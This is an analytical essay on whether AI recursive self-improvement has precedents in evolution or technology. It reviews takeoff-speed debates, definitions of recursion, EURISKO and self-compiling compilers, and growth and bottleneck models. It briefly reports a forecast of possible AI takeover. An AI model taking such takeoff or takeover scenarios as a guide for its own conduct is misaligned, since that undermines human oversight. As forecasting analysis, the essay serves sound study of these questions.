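# Is recursive self-improvement without precedent in evolution and technology?

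## The claim and the two comparisons it rejects

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps to make better AI, which in turn is better at making AI. The "self" need not be a single program rewriting itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of RSI, uses the term both when humans still do almost all of the research and when AI does all of it. By that definition, a laboratory whose models write some of the code for its next models already has a weak form of RSI.

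Interest in RSI comes largely from forecasting. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, say they study it because capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and they want to know whether to expect that growth to accelerate. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level a *takeoff*, which may be slow or fast, smooth or abrupt. An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff in which each AI system speeds up the making of the next so much that progress keeps accelerating.

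Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would bring growth about six times as fast as today's. Developers and governments could still watch weaker systems go wrong and adjust, whereas in a fast takeoff they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

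### Why forecasters use a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to base a forecast on. For example, a city can estimate how long a new tram line will take from how long the last thirty took. This estimate will often be more accurate than one made by adding up the stages in the city's own plan. The method works if there are enough past cases and whatever delayed the old lines is likely to delay the new one too.

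Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so forecasters rely on analogies, mainly to biological evolution and the ordinary development of technology.

Evolution by natural selection has no foresight. Heritable variations arise, and those that help their bearers reproduce become more common. This process worked on animals for some 500 million years before it produced humans, who then changed the planet abruptly. A message in a 1998 thread on the Extropians mailing list, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, describes the general pattern as long stability followed by a sudden leap. Astral Codex Ten gives the example that figures most in later arguments. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each involved roughly a quadrupling of the number of neurons, but the first changed little, while the second brought language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft. If AI follows the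 same course, developers may enlarge their systems many times with modest results and then find that one more enlargement, no bigger than the others, has far greater effects.

The essay also maps evolutionary time onto the history of AI. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the period since the mid-1950s, then the roughly seven million years between the chimpanzee-like ancestor and modern humans correspond to about one year. Astral Codex Ten itself rightly calls this comparison forced, since nothing ties the two timescales together. But the comparison explains why people who reason from evolution tend to expect little warning.

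Yet forecasters have to choose between two speeds in the evolutionary record, because brains improved over millions of years while the consequences of having a human brain arrived within a few tens of thousands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued for a fast takeoff since the 1990s, separates the two in a 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his account, steady selection on the human line improved brains at a roughly linear or accelerating pace, while human brains of constant quality, working on a growing pool of knowledge, produced returns that were roughly exponential or faster. He thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans only weakly suggests that general intelligence has a critical threshold, because seven million years leaves room for many separate adaptations to add up. Christiano discounts the leap for a different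 reason. Selection never favoured chimpanzees for doing science or building technology, so large gains in those abilities may have been easy to reach but unused. AI companies search for useful abilities on purpose, so they are less likely to miss such gains.

The comparison with ordinary technology suggests a gradual takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, expected the arrival of AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many techniques over decades or centuries and each technique gave others something to build on. Gears made steam engines possible, which in turn made railways possible. Astral Codex Ten observes that the Industrial Revolution hardly shows as a break on a chart of British economic output. Christiano expects smooth progress for a more general reason: anyone who can build an impressive machine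 this year could probably have built a slightly less impressive but still useful one last year. Chess programs, ships and computers all improved more or less in this way.

Technology has also had abrupt advances. Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was the first to fly at all, and the atomic bomb, which had no weaker version in service before it. So neither evolution nor technology supports a single forecast, and participants in the debate mockingly call trading such examples "reference class tennis". Still, people usually take evolution to suggest a long wait followed by a leap, and technology to suggest steady progress.

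Both readings leave out a similarity between evolution and technology. In each, the product changed a great deal while the improver, meaning whatever does the improving, seems to have stayed much the same. Natural selection worked without foresight when it shaped hominids, just as it had when it shaped fish. The engineers who designed jet engines had better tools and more knowledge than those who designed steam engines, but not better brains. RSI would change the improver itself, and the claim that AI fits neither comparison rests on that difference.

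### From Good's machine to a four-premise argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed such a process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before the dispute over precedents began. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines but declined to guess on what principles. He began the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

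Good reasons from the abilities of one machine to the machines that come after it. Another message from the 1998 thread, headed *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, plainly makes the further claim that the past offers no guide to what would happen next. Its writer denied that self-enhancing AI would behave like the rise of human intelligence or like a civilisation advancing through technology, "or like anything at all". The writer gave the mathematical reason that progress would depend on the current level of the thing that was progressing, and no longer on an outside process such as evolution.

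Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI can come to do the work that improves AI.
2. Nothing in evolution improved its own improver in this way.
3. Nothing in the ordinary development of technology did so either.
4. This feature largely governs the speed of progress.

Therefore neither evolution nor ordinary technology is a safe guide to the speed of an AI takeoff.

The conclusion is that both comparisons are poor guides to recursive self-improvement (RSI). This does not by itself imply a fast takeoff, so it is a weaker claim than Good's that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts three outcomes as RSI: capabilities may explode, progress may only speed up by some multiple, or the gains may fizzle out. A forecaster who accepts the argument should be less sure of a slow takeoff predicted from economic history,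 and equally less sure of a sudden one predicted from the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

Yudkowsky goes further. He holds that a process applied to itself should either peter out quickly or explode, because anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. This claim needs its own defence, since someone can accept all four premises and still reject it. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, makes a related distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He has become much more inclined to think that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, which he calls "far from inevitable". A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back.

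The first premise requires less than Good assumed. His machine surpassed people at everything, but the loop needs only AI that is good at AI research, and it can start with AI that does part of that research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers went from writing all the code themselves, to using chatbots for short snippets, to using agents that write and edit entire files. How much of the research this help accounts for is an empirical question.

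Premises 2 and 3 are historical, and whether they hold depends on how strictly "in this way" is read. On a loose reading, they look false. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post at the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that computers already help to design the next generation of computers and do more of the work each time. The commenter also argued that brains have shaped later brains through sexual selection, in which animals choose their mates. The premises are much easier to defend if RSI is defined strictly, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, because no animal or machine tool ever did that. But laboratories where people and models build the next model together do not clearly meet that definition either, and premise 1 would then describe something that has yet to happen. "Improving its own improver" has to mean the same thing in every premise, so the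 argument proves nothing if it uses the loose sense for AI and the strict sense for evolution and technology.

Premise 4 connects the difference to the forecast. AI differs from animals and steam engines in many ways, such as running on silicon, but a difference spoils a reference class only if it affects the quantity being forecast. Yudkowsky argues that AI's improving its own improver does affect it, using the example of the number of transistors on a chip, which for a long time doubled about every year and a half. Human designers thinking at human speed produced that rate. If they thought a million times faster, simple proportion would bring the doubling time down to less than a minute. Astral Codex Ten retells the example but cautions that other inputs would by then set the pace, because factories take time to build and experiments take time to run, however quickly anyone thinks. These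 are bottlenecks, necessary parts of the process that the loop does not speed up, and they are why premise 4 is qualified with "largely". If they are severe enough, the premise fails, and the record of ordinary technology becomes a better guide again even though AI is improving its own improver.

The absence of past cases does not settle whether an event is likely. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* makes this point through an exchange between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without transforming the world, so there is no reason to expect hominid brains to do so. The believer answers that the first self-replicating molecule had no precedent either. However, the exchange doesn't show how to tell whether a supposed break with precedent is real.

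### The main positions

Yudkowsky holds that recursive self-improvement (RSI) departs from both evolution and technology, and he calls it the "sharpest break with the past" among the reasons to expect a sudden takeoff. Hanson replies that tools have long helped to improve other tools and that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. The AI researcher François Chollet also regards self-improving systems as common. Christiano expects RSI to arrive as the ordinary automation of research, and he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it.

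Christiano's view is about the shape of the curve, but people often mistake it for a prediction that little will happen soon. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause.

The question is under debate in late 2026 because of a METR estimate that Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* presents the case of sceptics who hold that AI research has diminishing returns, so each further gain in capability should speed up the research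 by less.

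## What makes an improvement recursive

People use the word "recursive" for at least four processes, and ordinary technologies go through several of them all the time.

The simplest kind is repeated improvement by a fixed method. Suppose a robot practises picking up objects, and every night a training program adjusts its grip based on the day's failures. The robot gets better at grasping, but the training program does not change.

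Accumulation means that later work builds on earlier results. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a program that reads a string of ones and zeros and reports, after each new digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Starting from scratch each time takes n + 1 steps for n digits, but a program that keeps its last answer and its place in the string needs only two steps for each new digit. Over 100 digits, it uses 200 steps instead of 5,150. The hundredth digit still takes two steps, as the second did, so the program does not become better at improving.

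In feedback, a product helps make the next one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a bond that pays $10 a year (Hanson and Yudkowsky). An owner who spends the interest receives $30 over three years, while an owner who uses it to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest, so the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky uses this example to show how recursion affects growth, though he doubts that such simple equations can describe a self-improving AI. The example leaves out any improvement in the owner's skill as an investor, since the second owner gets richer faster while the interest rate stays the same.

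Finally, a process changes the improver when its product alters how later improvements are found. If the robot's software also rewrites the code that scores its practice attempts, and uses the new code to train the next version, the nightly training itself has changed. If the new scoring code is worse, it harms every later version. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots, reserves the term RSI for cases like this and uses "self-evolution" for cases where a robot only retains better skills.

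### Where writers draw the line

In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, which is whatever a process improves, from the meta level, which is the process that does the improving. He describes history as a series of these levels. Natural selection produced human brains, brains devised methods such as science and professional specialisation, and brains using those methods produced knowledge and then goods. Results often fed back to earlier levels. Farming, for example, supported more people, who could then specialise. But nothing that people made redesigned the brain. An AI that met Yudkowsky's strict definition of RSI would use what it produced to redesign its own intelligence.

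A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion Magic* asked why "recursive" should apply only to changes in mental architecture, when other changes can also raise the rate of growth. Hanson similarly argued that whether something looks new depends on how abstractly one describes it, and that growth through one channel has opened up others before. Yudkowsky replied that a description too coarse to include the feedback loop is a weak basis for extrapolating old trends. He is right, but a finer description can show that the loop exists without showing that it determines the rate of growth.

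*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts software into three levels. Self-modifying software changes its own code without getting better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. Self-improving software gets better within a fixed design. For instance, a genetic algorithm breeds and tests variants of a solution, and usually makes its large gains early. Recursively self-improving software "gets better at getting better". By this standard, buying more memory would not count as recursive improvement for a system, but inventing a faster type of memory might.

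Yampolskiy adds that a true RSI system should escape diminishing returns and make ever larger improvements. This requirement makes the definition much less useful for forecasting, because whether returns diminish is what forecasters want to find out. It also leaves no name for a system that rewrites its own methods and then runs out of ideas. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, keep the three grades but separate the top two by whether the improvement mechanism itself has improved. They also rename the middle grade "weak RSI" and put nearly all current language models and agents in it. They can therefore count as RSI a system that Yampolskiy would exclude.

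The philosopher Toby Ord makes the opposite choice in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He counts human-led research and gains that fizzle out as recursive self-improvement, as well as an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. His definition does not imply any particular speed of progress, which depends on the growth equation.

Writers also disagree about how much of the work AI must do. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) compares definitions from six decades. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, elsewhere calls this the "maximalist" version and contrasts it with a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound. Two people may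 therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun while agreeing on every fact about the laboratories.

Recent technical surveys mostly focus on what changes rather than on autonomy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines recursive improvement by whether a modification that the system keeps "changes how the next improvement is produced". AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly generates programs, tests them and keeps the best, does not quite qualify, because the rules for proposing and judging programs stay largely fixed even as the programs improve. Agents that edit their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, come closer, since the edited agent takes part in the next round. Systems fit this definition best when they also edit the component that makes the edits. The survey also notes that the agent with the best score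 today will not necessarily produce the best descendants.

Sunehag also requires a measurable gain. A system shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions. First, it must help produce its successor. A researcher can test this by altering part of the system and seeing whether the production of the successor changes. Second, the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work.

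The improvements must be comparable. A new model may need fewer resources to reach last year's target score simply because it starts closer to that score, while the next ten points are just as hard to gain as the last ten were for its predecessor. Sunehag therefore measures each improvement relative to the system that made it. He calls improvement recursive only when the gains continue along a sequence of systems, where each system helps produce the next and all are tested with the same evaluation.

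This criterion limits how long improvements of a fixed size can continue. If an improvement first takes 1,000 steps, that number can fall at most 999 times, so a longer run of gains generally has to bring larger improvements. Even simple procedures can meet the criterion for a while. Sunehag describes a program that searches an unsorted catalogue and keeps the partial sorting it does along the way, so each search takes less work than the last. Recursive gain is ordinary by this definition, and a claim that AI is unprecedented has to rest on how long the gains last or how large they become.

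*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a distinction that Duan and colleagues draw between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural if an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement. It is effective if, under independent assessment, it also yields better successors for a comparable budget. Niu and colleagues ask about structural recursion, and Sunehag about effective recursion. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes separating the two experimentally by having an updated improver revise itself twice on equal budgets, once with the knowledge it has gathered and once without it. If both revisions are equally good, the knowledge did not contribute.

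### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. An optimising compiler also applies rules that make the translated program faster without changing what it computes, for example by deleting calculations whose results are never used. Since a compiler is a program, it can compile itself.

Suppose programmers write a new optimising compiler and translate it with an old compiler that lacks its optimisation rules. The result contains the new rules but runs slowly, because the old compiler could not apply them to it. The programmers then run this slow version on the new compiler's source code, which produces a second version with the same rules that runs faster. When they run the second version on the same source code, it applies the same rules to the same text and produces a copy of itself, so further rounds bring no more gains.

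Yudkowsky puts the single gain at about 50%. Yampolskiy describes a variant in which the program optimises source code and then takes its own optimised code as the next input. He supposes a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and soon nothing. These figures are illustrative, but the gains would stop whatever the exact numbers, because the faster version has no rules that the slower one lacked and the extra speed only lets it finish applying them sooner.

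Self-compilation is therefore clearly feedback in which the method of improvement stays the same. It fails the test of Niu and colleagues because the faster version looks for optimisations exactly as the slower one did. It also fails Sunehag's because the faster version cannot make a comparable further improvement, whatever resources it uses. Yudkowsky nevertheless treats the compiler as a recursive process that stops improving, and Ord's usage would include an AI that behaved the same way.

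### EURISKO

EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could change its own method of searching for promising ideas. It searched using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying, such as looking at extreme versions of a design that already works. The program was special because heuristics that apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics, as the message *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* from the 1998 Extropians thread points out. EURISKO could therefore improve its own rules and then search with the improved ones.

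According to Yudkowsky, EURISKO modified some of the heuristics that governed its other heuristics. The modified heuristics worked noticeably better and made a few further changes to themselves, but then the process stalled.

EURISKO is best known for reportedly winning a naval wargame tournament with help from its author, Lenat. The win is weak evidence of recursive improvement. It suggests that the program and Lenat together found a good fleet, but it does not show how much of the work Lenat did himself, or that the revised heuristics made the search take less work than it would have with the original ones.

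Outsiders had not checked the results either. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, said that its author knew of nobody who had confirmed them or even seriously tried. The post suggested that EURISKO might be a "Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. A programmer who chooses which of a program's ideas to pursue can easily give such cues without noticing.

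Yudkowsky thinks the program stalled because it was far worse than a human at searching for improvements and soon used up the limited opportunities that each level of heuristics offered. According to a participant in the 1998 thread, Lenat concluded that people had already found most of the big improvements and that further progress would depend on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge. He went on to build Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge. A commenter on *Recursion Magic* complained that Yudkowsky speculated about the stall while ignoring the theory of Lenat, who had built the program.

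The two explanations imply different results for a stronger system. On Yudkowsky's account, a program that was much better at searching could keep going where EURISKO stopped. On Lenat's, knowledge was a bottleneck, so a better searcher would also have stalled unless it could gather that knowledge for itself. According to the 1998 message, Cyc's lack of progress proved Lenat wrong. But the message also claimed that Cyc stored its knowledge in an unsuitable form, and if so, its failure is weak evidence about whether the knowledge was needed. The question remains open without repeated runs of EURISKO under controlled conditions.

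### Whose self?

Compilers have kept improving for decades, despite the halt described above, because programmers add new rules to them. Whether the loop continues therefore depends on what one counts as the "self". With the compiler alone, the loop gives one gain and stops, but it continues if the programmers are included, and a faster compiler helps a little by shortening their waits.

It is also hard to say what counts as the self in AI. Salvaggio asks what the self is in recursive self-improvement, given that something outside the model often has to supply the signal that distinguishes better from worse. The point draws on *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey that treats every improvement loop as relying on some signal to replace human judgement. People write much of the data that models learn from, choose many of the tests and build the hardware.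 If the self includes all of them, "self-improvement" seems an inflated term for the work of an industry.

Yampolskiy finds it unclear what stays the same between generations of a program if each one replaces most of its source code, and he half-seriously suggests reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement". He also argues that when human scientists develop AI with ever better software tools, this is not really self-improvement, because the scientists do not change. He still classifies such work as "indirect" recursive improvement.

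One reply is that the term describes the structure of a process and does not require any single thing to persist through it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats RSI as feedback running through AI systems, people and infrastructure, rather than one AI rewriting itself. Sunehag makes this precise by including both the researchers and the AI agents within the system's boundary, keeping that boundary fixed when comparing successive generations, and counting human effort separately from machine computation.

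Counting researchers' time and computation separately matters because one can fall while the other rises. Suppose that one improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and one unit of computation, while the next improvement of the same size takes 600 hours and three units. If researchers' time was limiting the project, the second improvement will probably come faster than the first, but if the laboratory was short of chips, it may well come more slowly.

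The structural reply answers the charge that the term is meaningless, but it makes almost anything self-improving if the boundary is drawn widely enough. A market town would qualify, because its people, tools and schools all help to produce better people, tools and schools. Anyone who compares AI with a precedent must therefore draw the boundary equally widely for both. If an AI laboratory's researchers count as part of the improver, so does the toolmaker in a workshop. Once the boundaries match, the useful comparison is how much of the improver's work is done by its own products.

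### Four questions to ask of a loop

Four questions keep these distinctions apart, and they apply as well to evolution and machine tools as to software.

1. Do outputs return to the improver? If they don't, there may be repeated improvement or accumulation, but there is no feedback.
2. What share of the improver's work do the outputs do? A product that does 1% of the work can save at most 1% of it, however good it becomes at that part.
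3. Does each round make the next one easier or faster on balance? These can come apart, since Sunehag notes that comparable improvements may take more and more total work and still arrive sooner, if the process brings enough additional resources to bear.
4. Is the improver changed for the sake of improvement? A change can help later rounds by accident, or it can be made and kept because it helps them.

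The table lists the answers to the questions for the two programs. Here "the improver" means the compiler without its programmers in one case and EURISKO together with Lenat in the other.

| Question | Self-compiling compiler | EURISKO |
|---|---|---|
| Do outputs return to the improver? | Yes, the compiled version compiles the next one. | Yes, revised heuristics take part in later searches. |
| What share of the work do they do? | All of the translation, but none of the search for new rules. | A substantial part, though nobody has established how it divided between the program and Lenat. |
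| Does each round make the next easier or faster? | Compilation becomes faster once, and then no gains remain. | Apparently for a few rounds, and then no longer. |
| Is the improver changed for the sake of improvement? | Its speed is, but its rules are not. | Yes, EURISKO revised heuristics in order to search better. |

EURISKO deliberately changed its own improver but still stalled, so such changes alone do not make progress accelerate. Growth can also speed up without them. A bondholder who reinvests the interest earns more every year even if the interest rate stays the same. Similarly, an AI company could expand its research by spending its revenue on more and more copies of the same model, without the model getting any better at research.

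## How strong a loop must be before progress accelerates

In lectures from 1949, published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce, and some of their descendants have become more complex than they were. But a factory is normally more complicated than its products, because it contains both the plans for them and the equipment to carry out the plans. This suggests that machines that build machines should get simpler with each generation. Von Neumann concluded that machines must exceed a critical level of complexity to build machines more capable than themselves, and that the process can then become explosive. Below that level, successive generations degenerate.

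His own design combined a constructor, which builds whatever a set of instructions describes, with a copier, which duplicates the instructions. The machine builds a new body and puts a copy of the instructions inside. Any change to the instructions passes to every descendant, so improvements can accumulate.

Crossing von Neumann's threshold makes continued improvement possible but does not determine its speed. Each machine might build a slightly better one but take twice as long as its predecessor did, so the process would be recursive and still slow down. Progress accelerates only if the machines' ability to make the next improvement grows faster than the difficulty of making it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this comparison as a reproduction number, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Above 1, small improvements compound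 over successive development cycles, and below 1 their effects fade. Premise 4, that AI's improvement of its own improver largely governs the speed of AI progress, therefore depends on how strong the loop is.

### The growth equation

Economists usually describe the loop with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r, the *returns parameter*, determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r − 1), which behaves in one of three ways.

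- If r = 1, the growth rate stays at k. Capability grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with capability. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a date before which A passes every finite level.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as capability rises, so each doubling takes longer. At r = 0, present capability makes no difference and A rises in a straight line.

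*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the case where r is below 1 "fizzling out". The label is a little misleading, because when r is between 0 and 1, capability keeps rising without limit and by a larger amount each year, although its percentage growth rate falls.

Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field takes the asymptote literally, as a prediction of infinite capability on a particular date. He treats it as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before then, just as a population that grows exponentially eventually runs short of food.

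### Where r comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 for how researchers produce ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers pursuing the same ideas or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, the power of A is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so growth slows.

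That changes if AI supplies the labour. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build on this approach, and Ord sets out the basic step. Let A stand for efficiency, meaning how much research an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. Research labour is then C × A. Substituting this for L adds λ to the power of A, and if C stays fixed the result is the growth equation with

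r = 1 + λ − β

So progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, so does the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by about 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by about 0.76. Together, these effects make the growth rate about 15% higher. If β is 0.9 instead, the same doubling makes the growth rate about 19% lower.

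The table shows three loops that differ only in β. Each has λ = 0.6 and k = 1 per year, and starts at A = 1.

| β | r | A after one year | A after three years | Doubling time at the start | Doubling time after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 98 | 7.8 months | 3.1 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 20 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 months | 17.6 months |

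All three loops are recursive, with AI doing all the research and its improvements going straight into the next round. But one accelerates towards an asymptote at the end of year five, while in another the doubling time has almost doubled by year three. After one year the loops are still close together, and ordinary errors in measuring AI capability could easily hide the difference.

Fast progress is also a poor sign that r is above 1. With r at 0.7 and k at 10 instead of 1, A reaches about 2,150 after three years, far ahead of the accelerating loop in the table, even though its growth rate falls throughout. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly argues that raising baseline research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate.

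The derivation treats a more efficient AI as a larger number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Ord agrees that the equation describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence. But he regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. The lower bound holds only if researchers of the starting quality can keep finding efficiency gains. If no number of them could make some of the necessary discoveries, the equation is too optimistic.

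### When part of the work stays slow

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates efficiency from the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. This share matters because the parts of a process that don't improve limit its overall speed. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold. Those 90 days become 9, the other 10 are unchanged, and the project takes 19 days, so it is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI speeds up the same 90% a hundredfold, the project becomes about 9.2 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would be only 10 times as fast.

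Cunningham and colleagues find the same limit for AI software. They imagine that a model needs two processes, whose computing requirements add together, and that AI can improve only one of them. As that one needs less computing, the other accounts for nearly all of the total, and further improvements to the first hardly matter. In the growth equation, r falls as A rises. They call the result a growth spurt, which meets the condition for acceleration for a while and then stalls. A spurt can also end because a component has little room left to improve. If a piece of low-level code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed.

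A laboratory can get past a bottleneck by automating it too. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% lifts the ceiling from 10 to 100, so a laboratory that steadily automates its remaining tasks may keep raising the ceiling before reaching it. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, likewise treats AI's effect on a field of research as depending on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. A high score on tasks that AI already does well is therefore weak evidence about its total effect.

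### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Some bottlenecks are resources rather than tasks. AI researchers usually have to train models to test an idea, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that a shortage of training data could also slow software progress.

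How much a shortage of chips matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments, for instance by helping researchers choose better ones. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and AI then multiplies the labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 2 gives about 30 times as much research, and an elasticity of 1 gives 10 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, research almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour would make it fully double.

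In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two models of research to the data, using changes in the relative price of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with AI models. Researchers can run many tests on the same chips if small models are enough, but if they have to test ideas at nearly the size of the latest model, each generation leaves them with fewer tests per chip.

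Chips may also limit how much a laboratory can benefit from an idea after finding it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. If computing power stays at 10 units, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but further improvement adds nothing without more chips.

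The history also fits the explanation that laboratories expected to have more chips every year and so had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for different methods, though nobody knows how many exist. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, and revenue from better models pays for more chips. These points make a permanent cap on progress less likely, but chips could still hold back the loop for the few years that matter most to a forecast.

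### Generation time

The growth equation describes capability as rising continuously, but actual feedback comes in steps. An AI system has to help finish its successor before that successor can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each trip round the loop takes the *generation time*, and his August 2026 paper shows that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

If every trip around the loop takes at least a week, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date may be enormous but is still finite. An asymptote therefore requires the time per trip to shrink towards zero, quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Capability must also rise without bound over those trips, though the gain per trip need not increase and can even shrink, if it does so slowly enough.

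In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model that, as Ord retells it, meets both conditions. Solomonoff supposed that AI takes over the research behind the regular doublings of computing speed, so that each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so infinitely many doublings take place within four years.

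Whether there is an asymptote depends on how fast the intervals between doublings shrink. If the nth doubling took 2/n years (two years, then one year, then eight months, then six months), the intervals would still approach zero, but their total would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote. There would also be no asymptote if the intervals halved as in Solomonoff's model until they reached three months and then stayed there. Computing speed would be 32 times its starting level after four years and would then grow sixteenfold every year.

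Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on the generation time. The feedback loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds to decades. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model takes seconds, improving how laboratories train a model takes months, and inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if the slower ones made no progress. Ord describes one plausible course in which growth starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, settles into a much faster exponential once that time reaches its floor, and finally levels off.

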